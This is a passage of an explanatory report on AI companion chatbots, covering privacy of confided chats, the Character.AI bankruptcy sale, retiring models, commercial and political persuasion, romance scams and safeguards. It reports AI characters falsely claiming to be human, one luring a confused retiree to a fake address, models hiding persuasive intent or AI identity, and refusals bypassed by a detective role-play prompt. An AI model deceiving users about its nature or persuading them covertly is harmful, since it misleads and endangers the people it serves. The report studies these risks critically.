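Building such a chatbot took little skill. The models refused when the researchers told them to collect personal details, but complied when told to play a detective or investigator putting together a profile. Anyone who can write a system prompt could do the same, though they would also need a way to read the chats.

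Ordinary companies' chatbots already do much of what the reciprocal chatbot did, though no one means any harm. They express sympathy, ask personal questions and describe themselves as a safe place to talk. A company that only wants a friendlier product may therefore end up with nearly as full a record of its users as one that set out to build dossiers on them.

The company can also infer things that users never state. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 people's Reddit comments and asked it to infer details such as the writers' location, income and sex. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. Removing names from a chat history therefore offers limited protection, because months of remarks about a job, a street and a sister's illness may describe only one person.

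### Where a confidence goes

Messages go to the company's servers, which usually keep them so that the character can bring them up later. Staff or contractors may also read them. In 2025 contract workers told Business Insider that the chats they reviewed to improve Meta's AI often included users' names, phone numbers and intimate details. OpenAI said the same year that human reviewers read some conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, and that it may pass these to the police. Such reviews could save a life, but few people who call a chatbot non-judgmental imagine that a person might read what they tell it.

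The company may also train its next model on the chats. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University examined the privacy policies of six large American developers in 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats unless the user opted out. Character.AI does so too, according to its training disclosure, which Jones cites. A model can sometimes reproduce pieces of its training text, even though it does not store conversations as files. Zhan and colleagues mention earlier work in which GPT-2 leaked names and phone numbers this way. Deleting a chat does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it.

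Companies can also use chats to target advertising. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and adverts they see, though it said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or sexual orientation for adverts. OpenAI started testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. It said it does not sell conversations to advertisers and keeps adverts away from sensitive subjects such as mental health. Even if both companies keep these promises, they now have a commercial reason to learn what users want, which users tend to reveal when they confide in a chatbot.

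Courts can make a company keep conversations that its users have deleted. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have erased, including ones users had deleted. The order lasted until September. The court later required OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from users who were not parties to the case.

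### Privacy terms, leaks and fines

Companion apps have often given themselves wide permission to use the data they collect. In February 2024 the Mozilla Foundation, an internet advocacy group, reviewed 11 romantic chatbots and gave all of them its privacy warning. Ten said they might share or sell personal data, or gave too little information to rule it out. Only about half gave every user the right to delete their data.

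Mozilla also counted trackers, bits of code that report on a user's device or activity, often to other companies. The apps averaged 2,663 a minute, but this is misleading because one app produced 24,354 in a minute, more than four-fifths of the total. The review is nearly three years old, and privacy terms show what a company allows itself to do, which may be more than it does. But users cannot see what happens inside the company, so they have to rely mostly on the terms.

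What users tell a character can leak without anyone's permission. In 2024 a hacker took data from Muah.AI, a site for sexual role-play, including 1.9 million email addresses and users' descriptions of the characters they wanted. In 2025 researchers at the news site Cybernews found that two companion apps from one Hong Kong developer, Chattee and GiMe, had left a server open to anyone who knew where to look. It held more than 600,000 images and videos and 43 million messages from about 400,000 users, an average of over 100 messages per user. The server did not hold names, but it did hold IP addresses, which identify internet connections and could be matched to other leaks.

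Italy's data protection authority has taken the best-known action against a companion app. In February 2023 it ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had no valid legal basis for processing the data and no way of checking users' ages, although Luka said that minors could not use the app. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained its model.

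A careless or dishonest company can also misuse what people confide to humans. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp, which employs human therapists, agreed to pay $7.8 million after American regulators accused it of passing customers' health information to Facebook and others for advertising. A companion app keeps a much longer record, and its character may promise secrecy on the company's behalf when the company never decided to offer it.

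### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind down the platform if it received no workable bid. The platform still had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent about two hours a day on it. That figure comes from a US Trustee filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The US Trustee is the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies.

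The Trustee compared the chatbot's statements with the company's privacy policy. When a user asked whether conversations were private, the chatbot replied that it would not share them "without your explicit permission", but the policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. Character.AI had updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer, and the Trustee wanted to know what the company had told users in earlier versions. In November the Trustee appointed an ombudsman to advise the court on privacy.

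The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that it was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI selected it, and offered $10 million in cash. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's backer confidential. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that Character.AI then disclosed the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, and that the judge approved the bidder.

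Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes the contract that the two companies signed on 16 November. The contract required a court order that would let users' chats move to the buyer without further consent and protect the buyer from claims over past conversations. Character.AI's statements in the contract about user consent and age checks expired once the sale closed. The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for after the sale.

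The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to a plan to auction off Character.AI users' private chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats included sexual role-play and conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with "therapist" and "physician" characters. The buyer could have resold the data and ignored requests to delete it. Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

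The records for sale also included IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. A company may have good reason to note that a user seems to be in danger, but a buyer can then acquire that note, and it would be damaging if it reached an insurer or an employer. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports a warning from the Consumer Federation of America that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats.

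Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Character.AI set out the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer gets the platform and adults' accounts, characters and chat histories, but not the accounts or data of under-18s. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, so the terms could still change.

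Leaving out the minors' accounts is a real concession and meets one of the states' main demands, but it may not cover everything that children wrote. The states had objected to the sale of any chats that users created as minors, while the company's announcement refers to the accounts of under-18 users. A 19-year-old's account might therefore be sold with everything she wrote at 16. The company could also miss children who gave a false age when they signed up, unless it has identified them some other way.

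The sale also includes the AI models, which Character.AI may have trained on children's chats. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. Jones says it is still unclear whether the company used Sewell Setzer's conversations for training, and argues that the court should pause the sale until someone has examined how the company built its models. There is a precedent for going further than a pause. In 2022 American regulators made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy models built on data it had collected from children under 13 through its Kurbo programme.

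The announcement offers adults little beyond the buyer's stated commitment to high standards of safety and privacy. Character.AI says the deal "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer", and the price gives some support to that claim. Even if the whole $32 million were for the chats, it would come to about $1.50 per American account, and the buyer is also getting a brand, an app and the models. But a company that buys a platform to run it can still use the chats for advertising, or sell them later if the business fails again.

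There is also a good argument for moving the chats, because users who are attached to a character would lose it if its history stayed behind. The company says the transfer lets them carry on without interruption. Asking each user first would respect both this attachment and users' privacy. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in. Many inactive users would never reply, so their chats would not move. That would protect their privacy but make the platform worth less to a buyer.

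### When the company changes or ends a character

The company has complete control over both the character and the chats. In February 2023, days after Italy's order, Luka stopped Replika's characters from taking part in erotic role-play, a feature it had advertised and charged for. Partners that users had talked to for months now changed the subject or turned them down. Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide prevention resources. In late March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

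In an earlier paper, De Freitas and colleagues found that users felt their companion had become somebody else after that update. Those who felt this more strongly mourned more and valued the new version less, and experiments produced the same pattern. In other surveys by the team, users of companion apps said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn it more than other products they owned. These users had chosen a companion app and kept using it, so the result does not describe everyone who tries one.

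Some characters disappear completely. The companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023, and Jaime Banks collected accounts of the closure from 58 of its users. Some were fairly indifferent, while others described the loss as the death of someone they loved. Several tried to rebuild their companion on another app from saved conversations. These accounts are weak evidence of how common each reaction was, because the users volunteered and those who did not care had less reason to take part.

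The largest protest was over GPT-4o, a general assistant. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT without warning when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then returned it to paying users within days after an outcry. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep it. Roughly a quarter expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about half as many said they depended on it for work. Many posters objected mainly to having no say. Counting every protester as bereaved would therefore exaggerate the grief.

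OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that could still mean several hundred thousand people.

Teenagers' posts suggest that smaller disruptions can hurt as well. Namvarpour and colleagues found that teenagers described problems including outages, forgotten details and changes to the model. Knowing that the character was artificial did not prevent grief. The researchers also cite privacy research in which users of companion apps struggled to keep conversations they valued and to remove ones they regretted, because the company controlled storage and deletion.

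### Removing an unsafe model

There were strong reasons to retire GPT-4o. Most of the Stanford chat logs of delusional spirals in which the team could identify the model involved GPT-4o, as do many of the lawsuits against OpenAI. An unsafe model keeps doing harm for as long as it runs, while users' grief at losing it comes mostly at once. Waiting doesn't avoid that grief and probably increases it, because existing users grow more attached and new ones arrive.

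The main argument against removing a model is that the people most at risk from it may also be hurt most by losing it. Someone with no other confidant could lose their only support overnight. If 800,000 people still used a model and one in a thousand of them (an invented rate) reached a crisis over its removal, that would be 800 people. The studies of grief cannot provide a real rate, because they recorded what people wrote around the time of the loss and did not follow their health afterwards. They also cannot show how many users benefited from the removal, for example by sleeping better or calling an old friend.

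Users may grieve when a company repairs a model, just as they may when it removes one. Replika's users felt that someone had died even though their characters kept their names, faces and memories. If people love a character partly because it always agrees with them, correcting the sycophancy changes the character they love.

The company can still choose how to withdraw a model. Character.AI gave about four weeks' notice before it ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, and it limited daily chat time in the meantime. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, describes the change as part of the company's efforts on teen safety. Closing a model to new users first would also stop the number of attached people from growing. On balance, a company should withdraw a model that it has good reason to think dangerous, but it seldom needs to do so overnight.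 An exception would be a fault like that of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days, before many people could have grown attached to it.

Namvarpour and colleagues also recommend letting users take their data with them and giving them emotional support when they leave. Copies of old chats would have helped the Soulmate users who wanted to rebuild their companions. But if a company withdraws a model as unsafe, the copies could help a user recreate the character that was harming them. Uploading the copies to a second company would also give it everything the user had confided to the first.

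## Persuasion and fraud by a trusted character

Whoever controls a character can use it to influence what its users buy, believe and do. The company that runs it may want to sell subscriptions. An advertiser or a political campaign may pay the company to make the character favour a product or a cause. A criminal may set up a persona to steal from users. The company wants its customers to keep coming back, so it has some reason to treat them decently. An advertiser who needs only one sale, or a criminal who plans to disappear with the money, has less reason to do so.

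In most recent experiments, chatbots persuaded people who had first used them only minutes earlier, so trust may add less to a character's influence than one would expect.

### Upgrades sold through a companion

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and De Freitas and colleagues point out that all of these bring in more when users stay longer. A companion app can present an upgrade offer through a character the user is fond of, rather than through a button as an ordinary app does.

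Software used emotional appeals to persuade people before language models existed. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) gives the examples of "confirmshaming", in which a dialog box makes a refusal sound like a disappointment, and of on-screen characters that nudge people to act. Those characters had only a few fixed lines, whereas a language model can base its appeal on what the user confided minutes earlier.

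In January 2025 three advocacy groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about Replika. They alleged that its characters sent blurred romantic pictures that led to a paid subscription offer, and that the characters suggested upgrading at emotional or sexual moments in a conversation.

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, looked for dark patterns in five popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Dark patterns are designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended it. The researchers signed up for each app, explored the free version, then paid to explore the rest. They found many dark patterns in all five apps, including 87 instances of misleading, hidden or delayed information. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advert every time the user opened a chat. Linky had slot-machine games,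 and users got messages from strangers who might have been people or AI characters. Replika's sign-up survey asked about mental health, so the company could know that a customer was struggling before it offered her anything.

The audit covers what the apps display. The researchers sent the characters only a few messages, so it does not show what a character might suggest after six months, or how much users spend as a result. Paying for a companion is not a harm in itself, for example when someone enjoys voice calls with a character and can afford them. Offers are harder to defend when they arrive while the user is upset or make her feel responsible for the character's happiness. The experiments on manipulative farewells measured extra minutes and messages rather than spending, so they can't show how well such offers work.

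### Recommendations that a sponsor has paid for

When a third party pays, the user may not know that anyone is selling. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this on 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Participants chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

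| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot did not by itself make a significant difference to sales of sponsored books. Instructing the chatbot to persuade did, and a "Sponsored" label with a warning beforehand did not significantly weaken the effect. The chatbots praised sponsored books in nearly every case, but sales were best predicted by whether the chatbot raised doubts about the alternatives or described them without enthusiasm. The models chose these tactics themselves during each conversation, so this is a correlation. If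 the tactics do influence shoppers, the influence would be hard to notice, because a shopper can discount gushing praise more easily than a slight lack of enthusiasm for everything else.

Participants could then swap their book for one dollar. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, and the share who kept them was only about five percentage points lower after they learned of the sponsorship. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced people. That may be right, but the sponsored books were chosen at random from lists of popular titles, so readers lost little by taking one. A sponsor with a worse or more expensive product has more reason to pay for persuasion.

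OpenAI has said that adverts in ChatGPT are separate from its answers and do not influence them. If so, ChatGPT resembles the neutral chatbot that listed sponsored books first, which hardly changed what people chose. The larger effect would appear if a company let sponsors shape the recommendations. A letter to Meta from Senator Schatz's office (2025) raised a further concern that chatbots could use conversations with children to target adverts at them.

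A company that sells access to its users may also sell it to criminals. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* describes documents in which Meta projected that 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Those adverts appeared on Meta's social media platforms rather than in AI characters' messages, but they suggest that payment alone is poor evidence that a sponsor is honest.

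### Big sis Billie

A character can mislead someone badly even when nobody is trying to sell or steal anything. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, packed a bag to visit a woman he had met on Facebook Messenger. He had actually been talking to "Big sis Billie", an AI character that Meta itself had adapted from an earlier one made with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. Horwitz (2025) reported the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the chat transcript and interviews with the family.

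Wongbandue had never fully recovered from a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. The character flirted with him, said it had feelings for him and proposed meeting. He repeatedly asked whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL," and later gave him a New York address and a door code. His wife, his daughter and the police failed to stop him from going. He fell while hurrying to catch a train in the dark and died from his injuries three days later.

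Meta had put "AI" in small type under the character's name, and the conversation opened with a notice that AI generated the messages. But the first few replies pushed that notice off the screen, and beside the name was the blue tick that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. A confused man who asks a direct question will probably give more weight to the answer than to a small label. His daughter thought an honest answer would probably have put him off. Nobody can be sure of that, but having the character answer honestly would have put very little burden on Meta.

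Horwitz also obtained Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. It did not restrict characters from telling users that they were real or suggesting that they meet. It allowed false medical advice, because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". It also allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages on children, the company called them erroneous and removed them. At the time of the Reuters report, it had not changed the rules that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults. Meta declined to comment on Wongbandue's death.

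Probably nobody at Meta decided that Billie should invite a man to an invented flat, since a model playing a flirtatious role tends to suggest meeting without being told to. Meta could have forbidden this but had not. Two current or former employees who had worked on its AI products told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg had complained in meetings that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Four months after the death, Billie still invited a Reuters reporter to go out when they chatted.

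Other companies' characters also claim to be human. Phillips, writing in *The Ticker Tape*, asked several in November 2026 whether they were human. One on Character.AI replied, "Yes, I am," and another, playing Oscar Wilde, said he was "quite human". The Wilde character would fool few people, and a user in the middle of a story may want that reply. But a model can't reliably distinguish users who are playing along from those who need to know whether they are talking to a human.

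### Romance scams

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger builds a friendship or romance over weeks of messages and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal groups run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to write the messages. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, mainly survivors of trafficking, but 30 had held more senior jobs.

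Scam work suits automation. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff spent their time finding victims and winning their trust, almost entirely by text. The paper's abstract applies this figure to scam labour in general, but it comes from that one division. The researchers began asking about AI in 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT daily. They used it to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies.

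None of the insiders described an AI that ran the whole relationship. They said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model, and the groups had their most skilled people make the final request for money. A victim in 2025 was therefore usually dealing with a person assisted by AI. Gressel and colleagues expect full automation as models get cheaper and police raid more compounds.

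Researchers ran a week-long experiment to find out whether an AI could win trust on its own. Each of 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. The participants believed that the study was about how people form relationships online and that both partners were people. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent posing as a person. Both kept to friendly conversation until the last day, when each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

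Participants trusted the AI more than the human partner overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest in emotional trust and felt connection, and was not significant in perceived reliability. Participants also sent most of their messages to the AI. When the AI asked them to install the app, 46% did, compared with 18% when the human partner asked.

Several participants had briefly suspected the truth, often because the AI knew so much, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses. "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," one wrote afterwards. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. This was easy in hindsight, so it should not reassure anyone that people can spot an AI before being told.

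### How far 22 people can take the argument

The percentages mean that about ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. Everyone dealt with both partners, so the comparison depends on those who complied with one and refused the other. The gap would be statistically significant by an exact test only if all four who installed the human's app had also installed the AI's. The partners also recommended different kinds of app, the human a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool. The result on trust is firmer, but it too comes from 22 people, mostly connected to one university, after ten others had dropped out.

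Gressel and colleagues note that real scammers have months of practice, so the trained employees in their study were a weak human benchmark. This makes the AI's lead less impressive. The researchers also argue that their sample probably understates the danger, because university people know more about technology than typical victims do. That may be true for detecting an AI, but the study's request was also easier to agree to than a scam's. Installing a free app for a partner in a university study is a small favour in a setting that people have reason to think safe. Sending savings to a stranger is much riskier, so the 46% figure is almost no guide to how many people would do it.

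The experiment shows that an AI can pass as a human friend for a week with educated adults who had no warning. It does not show whether an AI could attract people who have not agreed to talk to it, or keep up the deception for months. Even a much lower success rate could be profitable for criminals, though. If running a persona becomes cheap, a group could approach a thousand people and still profit if it deceived only five.

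### Why friendly messages pass content filters

Content filters look for words that are harmful in themselves, such as threats, hate speech or demands for payment. In the early weeks of a romance scam, the scammer asks how an interview went or whether the victim has eaten. These messages are harmful because of the sender's purpose, which does not appear in the text. A different person may have taken over the conversation by the time anyone mentions an investment.

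The team tested three moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 250 invented week-long conversations covering only the trust-building stage. None of the tools correctly identified a scam. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but always for the wrong reason. For example, it labeled an affectionate joke about awkwardness as harassment. Meta's tool caught 97.6% of invented tax scams, which rely on urgency and threats, so its failure on the trust-building conversations was not simply due to poor filtering overall.

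A stricter filter would not solve the problem, because it would also block messages between new friends or partners who live apart, as well as companion apps that work as intended. The researchers used test conversations written by a model. They ran the test in 2025, so newer tools may do better. Still, any tool that reads one message at a time will have trouble detecting a fraud in which each message is kind.

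The team also instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to keep up a human persona, then asked each one in several ways whether it was an AI. None disclosed this in any test. Newer models may behave differently, but the characters that Phillips questioned suggest that the problem persists.

### AI against expert persuaders

Fraud relies on false identities, but an AI can also persuade people by arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person. The table gives the change in opinion compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

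| Persuader | Change in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped to choose the topics, researched them for pay and stood to win up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but they still lost.

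In a separate experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The result may not carry over to larger gifts, because participants had only £1 to give.

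The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision four and a half months later.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found AI similarly persuasive in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested seven models on 19,145 people, and the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

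### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of those experiments, the researchers arranged a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that could try to persuade users only when their conversations gave it an opportunity. They built a general assistant that could search the web and make images, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. Average trust in it rose over that time from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

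For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used the assistant without those instructions. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by one percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The one-point change was not statistically significant, although a finer scale based on three questions showed a small shift. The 21-point change is an immediate effect, and if it fades as Hackenburg and colleagues observed in their work, the lasting difference would be considerably smaller.

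The covert assistant rarely had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. When it brought up the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The rarity of these mentions only partly explains their smaller effect, because people who saw the argument also changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation.

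Users with the covert assistant were slightly more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. But they trusted it about as much as the other users trusted theirs, so a company that watched only its trust ratings would again have missed the effect.

The study is reassuring, but only about one political issue and one restrained set of instructions. Companions may offer more openings for selling than a general assistant does. Users rarely bring up basic income, but they often mention being lonely, sleeping badly or disliking how they look, and companies sell products for all of these.

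### Does trust add anything to a good argument?

For one-off political arguments, the number of claims seems to matter more than the relationship. The AI that beat the debaters wrote 294 words per reply, compared with their 54, and made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across their groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. Limiting the AI also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments by about 12 points, but their ratings of how understood they felt by only about 7.

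False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, so it would be too generous to say that good arguments persuaded people. Participants who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. A long list of claims persuades only people who believe a fair number of them, and these participants had little time to check, so every conversation probably involved some competence trust. The experiment shows that AI can persuade people without a long acquaintance, but not that it can do so without their trust.

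Trusting people tend to be easier to persuade, as in the Harborview experiment, but it is much less clear that making a chatbot more trusted makes it more persuasive. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people discuss a charity with one of eight chatbots, which were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Overall, the chatbot's personality did not affect whether people donated. Participants who trusted their chatbot more were more likely to donate. Yet people trusted the pessimistic chatbots less, felt worse after talking to them, and still tended to donate more. Perhaps generous people are also trusting, in which case trust would predict donations without causing them. The pessimistic chatbots may instead have increased donations by lowering people's mood.

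In the study by Velez and colleagues, the covert arguments had an effect of 0.060 standard deviations on people who had trusted their assistant beforehand and 0.021 on those who had not. The difference was far from statistically significant, so trust could have made no difference or quite a large one. It may be more informative to compare this assistant, which participants had used for three months, with the chatbot that moved opinions by 21 points, which was part of a survey.

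Trust probably matters most when there is no argument to assess. Someone hearing a case for basic income can weigh the reasons for it. Wongbandue's only reason to believe that a woman was waiting in New York was that she had told him so, and a scam victim has to take a friend's word about an investment that does not exist. None of the large experiments tested a request that rested only on the speaker's word. Gressel and colleagues came closest with their app, but their AI partner was also livelier than the human one, so trust may not explain why people complied.

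Trust may also help a character persuade people by giving it more chances to try. The covert assistant had little effect partly because it could rarely bring up its subject. People who talk to a companion for two hours a day would hear far more from it, and they might mistake a sales pitch for concern. If the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months, a character that can repeat the conversation every week has an advantage over a stranger.

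### Persuasion by real companions

Nobody has published an experiment in which an AI companion that people already loved tried to change their minds or sell them something. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only persuaders who were strangers to the participants, and they warn that persuaders whom people know and trust may do better. They cite research in which text messages from friends were unusually effective at getting people to vote. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people sought advice from language models for five days, and some of the models remembered earlier conversations. People with personalised models changed how they sought advice and shared information, but five days gave them little time to grow attached.

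Researchers could test whether trust in a companion makes its advice more persuasive without doing anything unethical, such as having a lonely person's companion push a bad investment. They could have companions that users already know recommend one of two equally good free books, chosen at random, and have an unfamiliar chatbot do the same for other users. If many more people followed the companion's recommendation, trust would be adding to the effect of the arguments. Researchers would need a companion company's cooperation. The company could also run the test alone, as a routine comparison of two versions of its app, and outsiders might never learn the result.

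## Safeguards and the part of the problem each acts on

Safeguards can change how often people use a character, how often it gives a bad answer, how readily people act on that answer without checking it, or how hard the character is to leave. The first three are factors in the earlier formula for expected harm. Because the factors are multiplied, two safeguards that each halve a different one would cut expected harm to a quarter.

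Halving a character's errors takes no benefits away from people, but halving the time they spend with it also halves the comfort and good advice they get. A safeguard can also improve one factor and worsen another, as when a teenager who reaches a time limit switches to a less safe app.

| What changes | Safeguards | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| How often people use the character | Break reminders, time limits, parental controls, age checks | Users dismiss them, give a false age or switch apps |
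| How often it gives a bad answer | Training against sycophancy, limits on claimed feelings, crisis protocols | The model passes short tests but gives way in long conversations |
| How readily people act unchecked | Disclosures and warnings | Users already know, or stop noticing |
| How hard it is to leave | Plain goodbyes, easy account deletion | Subtle hooks replace obvious ones |

### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

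Most disclosure laws make companies tell users they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this makes a chatbot less persuasive. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a fixed position. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

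One group saw no label. A second group saw the European Union's label for AI-generated content on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it. A third group saw the same label, but the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

| Disclosure | Participants | Average move towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
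|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 |
| AI label, persuasive intent and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The AI label made practically no difference, although 97.8% of the people who saw only that label remembered it. They probably learned nothing from it, since at least 98% of every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered a label.

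Telling people the chatbot's intent cut its effect by about half. People who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also wanted heavier penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot, which gives campaigns a reason not to disclose their intent unless the law requires it.

This is good evidence for disclosing intent before a short political conversation. It may not apply to advertising, since a "Sponsored" label and a warning hardly affected the book shoppers in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The results may differ because that label disclosed a payment but not how the chatbot would try to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect may weaken as people get used to the disclosure, and that a dishonest operator could misstate its purpose.

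A card can quote the written goal of a campaign's chatbot, but a companion may flatter its users or cling to them because of how the company trained it. Its instructions might contain nothing worth disclosing, so the company would have to describe the model's tendencies, such as agreeing with users too often. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, knowing about sycophancy gave users only partial protection.

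Warnings can also backfire. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes how people who repeatedly see the same warning begin to treat it as background text. It adds that they may take a line such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) designed labels to warn users about manipulative tactics. In interviews for the paper, people paid most attention to labels inside the conversation and less to anything that took effort to open. The resulting design has one compulsory label, which appears after the user has had time to read the manipulative message, and optional explanations from then on.

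### Reminders that the character is not human

Supporters of repeated reminders hope to interrupt users' attachment. The New York lawmaker Alex Bores told Gothamist, in *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, that people who know a chatbot is an AI still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts this. The idea is plausible because the Glasgow interviews suggest that users temporarily forget what they are talking to, but nobody has shown that reminders reduce attachment.

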